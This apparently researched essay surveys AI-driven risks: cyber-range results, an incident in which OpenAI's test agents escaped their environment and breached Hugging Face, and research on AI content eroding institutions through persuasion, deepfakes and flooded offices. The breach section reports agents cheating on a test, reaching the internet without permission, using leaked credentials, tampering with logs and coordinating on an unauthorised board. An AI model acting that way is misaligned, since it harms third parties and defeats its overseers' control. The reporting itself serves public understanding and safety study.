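GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Few human teams could offer one attempt for $168, and at that price $10,000 would pay for almost 60 attempts.

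These results are not equivalent to attacks on real companies, for several reasons. None of the three ranges had human defenders. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, on Zero Energy, AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows security feature, and that a setup error put the models further inside the network than intended. Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. That finding may be compatible with these results, since "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection.

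Even so, many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. He does not claim that the models could do this without a capable security team noticing.

Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests. AISI's results partly support this, because GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the April version of Mythos Preview. But this ability is harder to keep from attackers if two companies have models with it, so the objection weakens Anthropic's claim to be exceptional more than it weakens the concern about cyberattacks.

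The ability is also spreading to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the leaders in cyber capability, while those released in the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind. They can also be very cheap to run. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the cost of one long range test as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are costs per attempt, not per success, but an attacker who can afford 70 times as many attempts may not need the best model.

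### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The main events were as follows:

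- **26 May:** Agents in an earlier training run reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- **8 July:** Agents escaped through the rebuilt Artifactory service.
- **10 July:** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents.
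- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which its staff had detected earlier that week, and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data.
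- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the breach to its agents, and it announced this publicly the next day.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published its technical report. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for solutions to test questions, though nobody had told them to attack it. Most of the questions they discussed with one another (93%) came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents had already found the hidden answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model had obtained its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

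The damage seems to have been limited, considering how much access the agents gained. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. But the agents obtained production credentials and some private data, and both companies had to rebuild or secure the affected systems.

The independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), supports the account of the attack itself and describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June not to stop the test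 therefore fell outside their investigation, and the evidence about it comes from OpenAI. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Traceable, but not always noticed

OpenAI connected its agents to the breach by comparing records. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the breach. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account. Each clue was specific enough to link this group of agents to Hugging Face.

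When the causal chain is short, investigators can use credentials, accounts and server records to trace an intrusion to its source without a theory of how society works, provided the records survive. Greenblatt notes that the agents' attempts to deceive the test's scoring system included trying to tamper with logs. An attacker who succeeded in altering a victim's logs would be much harder to trace.

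A harm that is easy to trace can still go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. Eight weeks passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access on 26 May and OpenAI's public announcement, even though the company's staff had seen warning signs. On 18 June 2026, there was also unauthorised access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this breach in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it occurred. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems within days and could protect itself before it knew who was responsible. The Australian government had no such opportunity during those 12 weeks.

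## How AI-generated content can wear down institutions

People can gradually erode an institution while using AI exactly as its makers intended, without the break-in that a rapid compromise requires. A working draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describes how this could happen. The draft is mainly theoretical, so it is better evidence of how the damage could occur than of how much has occurred.

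One model, which follows political scientists of the 1960s, divides the feedback loop between citizens and government into three stages. An institution takes in votes, letters, complaints and lawsuits (input), weighs them and reaches a decision (processing), and tells the public what it decided and why (feedback). Suppose a city's transport office wants to cut a bus route. Residents write in, staff read the letters, and the office publishes its decision with reasons that residents can challenge. The loop fails if the letters cannot change the decision or if nobody can understand the reasons. The model is a simplification, because real institutions often carry out several stages at once.

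Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify seven ways in which AI can weaken this process.

| Where the damage occurs | Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public beliefs and input | Belief homogenisation | People who use similar models express a narrower range of ideas |
| Public beliefs and input | Belief reinforcement | Agreeable assistants make people surer of what they already think |
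| Processing | Congested bureaucracy | Offices receive more submissions than staff can read |
| Processing | Epistemic flood | Plausible content arrives faster than anyone can check it |
| Feedback and accountability | Unauditable authority | Nobody can establish why an AI system made a decision |
| Feedback and accountability | Normative centralisation | A model's developer shapes the values behind public decisions |
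| All stages | Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on AI companies |

None of these failures requires an output that is false, abusive or against a developer's rules. Developers usually test a model by checking its answers one at a time, and a polite, accurate letter about a bus route would pass. Checking that letter alone would not show how much staff time it takes up or whether it resembles thousands of others that the same model wrote.

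Better alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) solves only part of the problem. Even a perfectly aligned model would make it easy to flood an office with letters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute some of the failures to alignment itself, because training a model to be safe and agreeable can also make its ideas less varied.

### Narrower public debate

After training a model on a large collection of text, developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. The model then gives fewer answers that raters consider unhelpful or unsafe, and more that are uncontroversial. It may still imitate many styles of writing while expressing fewer ideas than human writers do.

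This hardly matters when one person asks for help. But if 1,000 residents use the same few assistants to write to an official about the bus route, most of the letters might discuss cost and emissions, because the assistants usually suggest those points. Even night cleaners who need the bus to get home might send polished letters about emissions. The official would see wide agreement about what is at stake, although much of it came from the assistants, and would learn far less than the residents know.

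Decades of research on political media suggest that newspapers and broadcasters seldom convert people outright, but do affect which issues get attention and how people describe them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accordingly expect AI to narrow the range of ways a problem is described in public debate, rather than win a population over to one ideology. This narrowing would make it easier for a group to overlook something important. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to agents that do research for people. If developers train these agents on overlapping data, the agents may all come to favour the same ways of gathering and judging evidence.

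The opposite effect is also possible. Public consultations have long favoured organised and well-funded groups, and an assistant can help residents be heard if they write badly or speak another language. Much depends on whether people use assistants to express a view they already hold or to form one. Companies also have a commercial reason to build models that produce more varied ideas, because scientific research needs them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this, but expect the incentive to be weak in government communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where people often prefer safe and consistent wording.

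Assistants can also reinforce people's beliefs at the same time. An assistant that remembers its user and is built to please him may keep supplying arguments for his existing opinion. Two neighbours on opposite sides could then write similar-sounding letters while each becomes less willing to reconsider. For this to harm society, assistants would have to replace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory would have to become common, and companies would have to gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that earlier fears about "filter bubbles" on social media were overstated, so some caution is sensible. But they think assistants may have more influence than social media because an assistant can respond to a particular person's doubts.

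The same ability could help assistants correct false beliefs. An assistant might explain an opposing argument in terms its user cares about, or point out errors in a political speech while the user listens. Marchal and colleagues call this second role an "epistemic backstop". They say the assistant must know the subject, including whether experts disagree about it, explain its evidence and reasoning clearly enough for someone to prove it wrong, and be honest about what it does not know. The company providing it must also be able to make money from a product that contradicts its customers. Even then, if most people relied on the same few assistants, one mistaken correction could mislead all of those people.

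### Overloaded offices

Public offices have long relied on the effort of writing to keep the number of submissions manageable. An appeal may take an evening to write, so most people never send one. Even without AI, people can still overwhelm an office. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI now lets one person produce thousands of different, plausible requests with almost no effort, and the law often requires an office to process every one.

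Delays rise sharply as submissions approach the number an office can handle. Suppose one can handle an average of 100 submissions a day, and arrivals and handling times vary at random. In the standard M/M/1 queueing model, a submission takes an average of 1/(100 − *a*) days from arrival to completion, where *a* is the average number of arrivals a day. With 80 arrivals, that is 0.05 days, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 90 it is 0.1 days, and with 99 it is a full day. With 100 or more, waiting times never settle at a stable average. At 120 arrivals a day, the backlog would reach about 5,000 after 250 working days, and a new submission would wait about 50 days.

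Letters that are harmless individually can therefore cause harm together. Going from 80 letters a day to 81 adds just over a minute to the average time. Going from 98 to 99 adds half a day, even if the extra letter is equally sincere and well written. Each sender may still have a reason to write more often to get noticed, even though this makes everyone wait longer. Game theorists call this a congestion game. Real offices can hire staff or answer identical letters together, so the exact figures matter less than how sharply the delay grows as an office nears its limit.

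Offices can also use AI for triage, sorting submissions by urgency or importance. If triage doubled the office's capacity to 200 submissions a day, and 99 arrived each day, each would take less than five minutes on average. But if easier writing also doubled arrivals to 198 a day, the average would rise to half a day.

Filtering out mass-produced letters can also remove genuine ones. Suppose 80 genuine letters and 40 mass-produced ones arrive each day, and a filter removes 90% of the mass-produced letters but also 5% of the genuine ones. The office is left with 80 letters and its original 24-minute average, but it has ignored four real people that day, or about 1,000 in a working year. A stricter filter would remove more genuine letters, and a looser one would let the queue grow.

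Software that detects AI-written text is a poor basis for such a filter. Light editing makes detection less reliable, and many genuine residents use AI to help them write. Offices that use a filter need to measure its error rate, check that the errors do not fall mainly on particular groups, and let people contest a rejection. Simpler barriers, such as longer forms or a fee for faster treatment, reduce the volume, but people with time and money get past them most easily.

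Another response is to change how the public takes part. On some structured deliberation platforms, participants vote on short statements and software identifies those supported by people in otherwise opposed groups, so sending 1,000 polished essays gives nobody an advantage. A government can also choose a panel of citizens by lottery, which makes mass impersonation difficult because nobody can volunteer.

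Taiwan tried this in 2024, after fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media. It convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens favoured making platforms liable for such advertisements and requiring labels on unsigned ones. The resulting law had support from several parties, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. That is encouraging, though we can't tell from this figure how much of the effect came from the panel and how much from the law. Audrey Tang, one of Guzman Piedrahita's many co-authors, was Taiwan's digital minister when the panel met.

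Deliberation of this kind needs proof of personhood, a way to verify that each participant is a real and separate person, preferably without revealing who they are. Otherwise one operator could cast thousands of votes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also want regulators to adopt a citizens' assembly's recommendations or explain publicly why they have not. Deliberation suits policy questions, such as whether to cut a bus route, but it would do little for an office that must decide thousands of individual benefit appeals.

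### The cost of checking

Newspapers, courts and election officials also have to establish which claims are true. Their main difficulty is verification asymmetry, which means that plausible content is much easier to produce than to check. The New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024 are a well-documented example.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a street magician he knew at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. By 10:13 he had two recordings imitating Joe Biden's voice, for which the magician received $150. A calling company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 the following evening. These details come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator.

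Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' figure of 25,000 voters is probably too high. It matches the top of a call-monitoring service's early estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 calls, which the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office included in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (Rogers, 2024), another early report, put the number of people reached at roughly 20,000. The FCC's lower count is more reliable because it comes from company records that investigators obtained by subpoena.

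The response took far more work than the calls. A former chair of the state's Democratic Party, whose number appeared on the caller ID, left dinner that evening to correct the message and spent the next day doing the same. The FCC, the state attorney general, a national task force of attorneys general, the US Justice Department and a telephone industry group joined the investigation. They traced the calls from one telephone company back to the businesses that had supplied them. The state named one of those businesses on 6 February, two weeks after the primary. The magician made Kramer's part public on 23 February.

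The legal proceedings lasted much longer. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A telephone company that carried the calls agreed separately to pay $1 million. A jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had told the jurors he meant the calls as a warning about AI. The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, also sued him and won a permanent ban on similar calls.

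The case is strong evidence that a deception can take much less effort than the response to it, even though the $150 does not include the cost of placing the calls. AI explains only part of the difference. The White House confirmed the next day that the recording was fake, but investigators needed weeks to find its source, partly because Kramer had falsified the caller ID, a technique that predates voice cloning. The case is much weaker evidence of damage to the election. The FCC had to establish that Kramer intended to deceive voters, but not that anyone stayed home.

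The asymmetry becomes a systemic problem when such episodes are frequent. To correct a false claim, officials must find its different versions, trace them, write a rebuttal and get it to the people who heard the claim, all before the election. AI makes it easy to multiply the versions. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that senders can also tailor them to small groups, so a rebuttal may never reach the people who saw a particular claim. Honest material also adds work, because a newsroom that receives 500 plausible tips has to check them even if most turn out to be true.

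Ferrara calls the extra cost and delay an "epistemic tax". One of his examples is AI-generated receipts, which are now so realistic that employers have to compare expense claims with other records rather than rely on a quick look. The tax also falls on honest employees, who wait longer to be reimbursed.

Two responses could narrow the gap between producing and checking content. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some public agencies answered hoaxes within minutes with accurate, funny posts that people wanted to share. This requires skilled staff and an existing audience, and it may not keep up with a much larger volume of hoaxes. AI can also do some of the checking, such as gathering evidence and searching for earlier copies of an image, but it needs reliable original sources. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents could generate content that appears to come from several independent sources,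 and a fact-checking system might mistake this repetition for confirmation.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also protect people who don't make them. Suppose a viewer correctly identifies 90% of genuine video clips and 90% of fake ones. The table shows how she would judge 1,000 clips.

| Share of clips that are fake | Genuine clips she judges genuine | Fake clips she judges genuine | Chance that a clip she judges genuine really is |
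|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 5 | 99% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 80% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

The last column is the fraction of the clips she accepts that are genuine. When 80% of the clips she sees are fake, for example, it is 180/260. She is as good at judging clips as before, but she should be less confident that a clip she accepts is genuine, because more of the clips she sees are fake.

Now suppose a genuine clip shows a mayor taking a bribe, and he claims it is fake. If 5% of clips are fake, a viewer who thinks this one looks genuine has less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If 80% are fake, the chance is 31%. A voter who needs to be at least 90% sure before abandoning the mayor should give him the benefit of the doubt once more than half of all clips are fake. Other people's forgeries have made the mayor's lie more believable. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) introduced the term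 "liar's dividend" for the help that deepfakes give to liars who want to escape accountability for things that really happened.

Because the voter is reasoning well, telling people to be more careful won't easily solve the problem. Ferrara argues that societies may rationally start to discount digital evidence altogether. The mayor benefits when voters think fakes are common, so exaggerated warnings about deepfakes could help him as much as the fakes do. The relevant estimate is how many clips like this one are fake, so he gains little if hardly anyone forges videos of mayors. The same doubt would also protect an innocent mayor from a forged clip.

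Extra checks can restore confidence, but they add work. Suppose each check is 90% accurate. When 5% of clips are fake, a clip that passes one check is more than 99% likely to be genuine. When 80% are fake, a clip must pass three independent checks to reach that level. The checks must be independent because three viewers fooled by the same flawless imitation of a voice provide little more evidence than one.

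Provenance records offer a different kind of check. A camera or publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and the record can then show where the file came from and how people have edited it. This works only if the recording device is secure, websites keep the record, and viewers can read it easily. Even then, the record can raise confidence in a signed clip but cannot prove that an unsigned one is fake. Provenance therefore suits official announcements better than leaks. A bystander's phone may not sign its videos, and if voters come to expect signatures, the mayor can use the missing signature to cast doubt on the bribery clip.

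Ferrara recommends that institutions rely less on whether something looks real and more on how it reached them. A bank, for example, can call a customer back on a known number instead of trusting a familiar voice. Such procedures have to be easy to use, or they will shut out people who lack lawyers, special software or verified accounts.

### Accountability and power

Besides reading its letters and checking its evidence, an institution must answer for its decisions. Suppose an AI system refuses someone a disability benefit. A lawyer could question a human official under oath, but the system's written explanation may not match how it reached its decision. The system may also decide far more cases than reviewers can examine, perhaps millions, and trade secrecy may keep them from inspecting the model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this unauditable authority. They recommend keeping detailed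 records of the information and model version used for each decision. More reliable explanations would help, but they would not solve the problems of volume and secrecy.

Normative centralisation can occur even when a model works perfectly. A government that buys a model also gets the developer's rules about what the model should refuse to do and which views it should treat as reasonable. If officials lack the skill or authority to change those defaults, they bring a company's values, which no voter approved, into public decisions. Governments can use open-weight models instead if they have the computing power to run them and can agree on whose values the models should follow.

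Power concentration is the broadest and most speculative of the seven failures. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need taxes, workers and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil revenue tend to be less accountable, and AI that replaced much human labor could have a similar effect. This is close to the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their participation in the economy, culture and the state.

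Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that institutions may now have years rather than decades to adapt to AI-generated content, and that AI could weaken the capacities they need to adapt. They are replying to people who expect institutions to adapt without much intervention, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Companies that lose money to forged receipts have an immediate reason to change their procedures and can usually afford to, so the argument is less convincing for them. It is more convincing for an office that is already months behind with its letters and has no staff to spare for designing a better consultation.

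## What has been observed of gradual erosion

The idea that AI-generated content erodes institutions combines four claims: that the content persuades people, that it circulates widely, that it lowers trust in genuine sources, and that it leads institutions to make worse decisions. These claims need different kinds of evidence. For example, an experiment can show that a chatbot changes people's minds, but not how many voters will argue with one. The later claims also do not always depend on the earlier ones, since a flood of letters can slow down a benefits office without persuading anybody.

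Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues believe that all seven failures they describe are already visible to some degree. So far, the evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger than the evidence that it has damaged institutions.

### Persuasion

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paired 900 Americans with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for short online debates. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time. Without it, GPT-4 and humans did not clearly differ in persuasiveness.

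Later models do not seem to need that advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

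AI beat every group of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
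|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI was probably more persuasive because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more checkable claims also changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This last result matters most for institutions, because changing someone's mind with relevant facts does no harm.

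The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but the experiments did not test this. Participants were also paid to hold a long conversation with a stranger, and few voters would hold one for a political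 campaign.

### Circulation

Researchers have found fewer AI fakes in elections than they had feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases from a database kept by the magazine *WIRED* and found that half involved no intent to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, by hiring an impressionist or a skilled photo editor. The database covers only cases that journalists noticed, but the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 American election. It found that people who spread falsehoods still relied mainly on older methods, such as misrepresented images.

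The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertisements, counted the ads that campaigns had made or altered with AI in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

| Date of count | AI advertisements found | Estimated spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | Not reported | About $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
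| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| Last weekend before the election | Close to 300 | More than $187 million |

The October figures come from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and the final ones from CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the group's staff compiled its counts by following news reports, searching for advertisements that disclosed their use of AI, and looking for signs of AI in others. They say the totals are too low because no federal law requires disclosure and subtle edits are hard to spot. By October, only 27% of the advertisements they had found carried a disclaimer. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of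 state laws.

Spending rose more than 3,000-fold in two years but was still a small part of all spending on political advertising. Before the election, the advertising tracker AdImpact projected a total of about $10.8 billion for the cycle, so $187 million would be less than 2%. Spending is also a poor measure of deception. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, inside a Trojan horse with other politicians in Greek armour. Hardly anyone could have mistaken this for a real event. A viewer could more easily believe another advertisement, which showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

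El-Sayed won, as did James Talarico in Texas, whose opponent's campaign had released a fake video of him defacing a Bible. Campaign strategists in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the advertisements had made little difference, partly because many were absurd. This is informed opinion rather than a measured effect. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans in a year when voters turned against them, so Republican candidates could have lost even if the advertisements had helped. Political advertising usually has small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) estimated an average effect on vote choice of less than one percentage point across 59 experiments on American campaign advertisements.

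Covert campaigns seem to have reached few voters. According to CNA, the research company Graphika studied three groups of X accounts with links to China and found that most of the attention to them came from within their own circles. Other fakes spread further through sources that people had reason to trust. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* reports that after a Border Patrol agent killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, mainstream news media and at least one member of Congress circulated an AI-generated picture of the shooting. Even a few such mistakes could matter, because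 readers rely on newsrooms to filter out fakes.

Chatbots may fail to help voters who turn to them. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a research institute on law and democracy, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including those they had generated themselves.

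None of these counts measures how many people saw AI-generated falsehoods, or how often. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content in scams and blackmail as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

### Trust in genuine sources

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the most direct test of the liar's dividend, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal and then read a made-up response. In some versions, the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. This won back more support than apologising or saying nothing, and it worked on supporters of both parties.

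In one study, falsely calling a scandal fake worked when participants had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had seen a video of it. On this evidence, a mayor filmed taking a bribe would gain little by calling the clip a fake. The false denials also did not reduce participants' general trust in the media. However, the researchers collected their data before convincing video generators became widely available, so viewers may now be more willing to doubt a video.

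Two other sets of experiments did find a loss of trust. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people unsure what to believe than fooled, and those who felt unsure had less trust in news on social media. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) asked 2,735 Americans to judge headlines, of which between 17% and 83% were false. Participants who saw a larger share of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, although they judged individual headlines just as well. A careful reader who thinks fakes have become more common would react in roughly the same way. But the experimenters chose what participants saw, and few people's ordinary reading is even 17% false.

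Outside experiments, long-running surveys show large falls in trust, but most of the decline came before generative AI. In 1964, 77% of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. The Pew Research Center put the share at 20% in 2022 and 17% in 2025.

Gallup asks Americans whether they have at least a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share who said they did was 72% in 1976, 45% in 2018 and 34% in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025 it was 28%. Trust fell by about 2.8 points a year in the four years before ChatGPT and by two points a year in the three years after. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of more than 40 countries found that average trust in news stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025.

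These figures show no sign that AI has accelerated the decline, though they cannot rule out a small effect. Trust in government also had little room left to fall, and it tends to follow people's opinion of the party in power. An article in IPS Journal cites the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 39% of Americans agreed that they trust the government to do what is right, more than twice Pew's figure. Because results also depend on how the question is worded, each survey is best compared only with its own earlier results.

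The article also reports that the share of Americans who consider vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. It attributes the fall less to new scientific evidence than to declining trust in institutions and sources of information. Much of that decline happened without generative AI, so anyone who blames AI for distrust has to explain why trust fell earlier for other reasons.

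Distrust of AI companies is separate from distrust of institutions. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures at the midterms. These people may distrust OpenAI while trusting their local court or newspaper as much as before. Distrust of institutions may also contribute to distrust of AI, since the IPS Journal article argues that people who already distrust their government are less willing to accept AI.

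According to KPBS, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. This shows that people worry about AI, but it does not show that they rejected the results or had even seen a deepfake.

### Workload and decisions

AI can harm institutions without changing public opinion, by giving them more to read and check. There is good evidence of this extra work in a few places.

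Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. His project used to pay people who reported security flaws. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, so volunteers had to read more than three times as many reports to find each one. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026, partly to discourage worthless AI-written reports, and honest researchers lost their rewards too. AI may not explain the whole change, since in mid-2025 Stenberg judged only about a fifth of reports to be obvious AI output.

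Courts face a similar burden. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, most often citations of cases that do not exist. It had passed 1,000 decisions by spring 2026. Somebody caught the invented material in all of them, so they are evidence of wasted time rather than of wrong judgments. Judges may have missed invented material in other cases, but nobody knows how many.

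Public consultations attracted large numbers of fake comments before generative AI existed. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from a single college student. AI mainly makes fake comments harder to recognise, because it can word each one differently.

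A more recent case comes closer to showing an effect on a decision. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality agency narrowly rejected rules meant to reduce pollution from gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through a platform that offers AI-written messages. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that when staff contacted some of the supposed senders, a few said they knew nothing about the comments. The board also heard from industry and residents in other ways, and no one has shown that the comments changed a vote.

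In science, the software company Pangram used a detector it sells to estimate that AI had written 21% of about 76,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. AI-written reviews are not necessarily bad. In a randomised trial at the 2025 conference, AI gave reviewers private comments on their drafts. About 27% of those who received comments revised their reviews, and the revised versions were more informative.

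There is better evidence of damage to the signals that institutions use to judge quality. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million scientific papers that researchers had posted online before peer review. When scientists wrote without AI, papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a journal. When they had probably used AI, the relationship reversed. An editor who still takes sophisticated writing as a sign of good work will now often be misled. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagined the same problem arising with fluent letters.

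*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates how the loss of such a signal could affect hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Before AI, a cover letter written specifically for the job was a sign of effort, and employers rewarded it. After AI made such letters easy to produce, employers gave them less weight. In a simulated market where employers learn nothing from letters, they hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

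This is probably the clearest available link between easily produced text and worse collective decisions. But the hiring figures come from a model of the market rather than a direct count, and employers can respond by using tests or interviews. A public office may find it harder to replace letters as a signal, because it cannot interview everyone with an opinion on a local issue such as a bus route.

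### The sceptical case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They address three ways AI might make the problem worse.

- **Quantity.** The internet already contains far more falsehoods than anyone reads. What limits their influence is demand, which comes mostly from a small group of people who are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. Additional supply will therefore mostly go unread.
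- **Quality.** People who spread falsehoods could already make them look credible with ordinary editing software, but many do not bother. Their audiences accept a story because it suits what they believe, so better pictures add little.
- **Personalisation.** A model can write a different message for each voter, but the sender still needs accurate data about those voters and a way to reach them. Targeted political messages have also had limited effects in earlier research.

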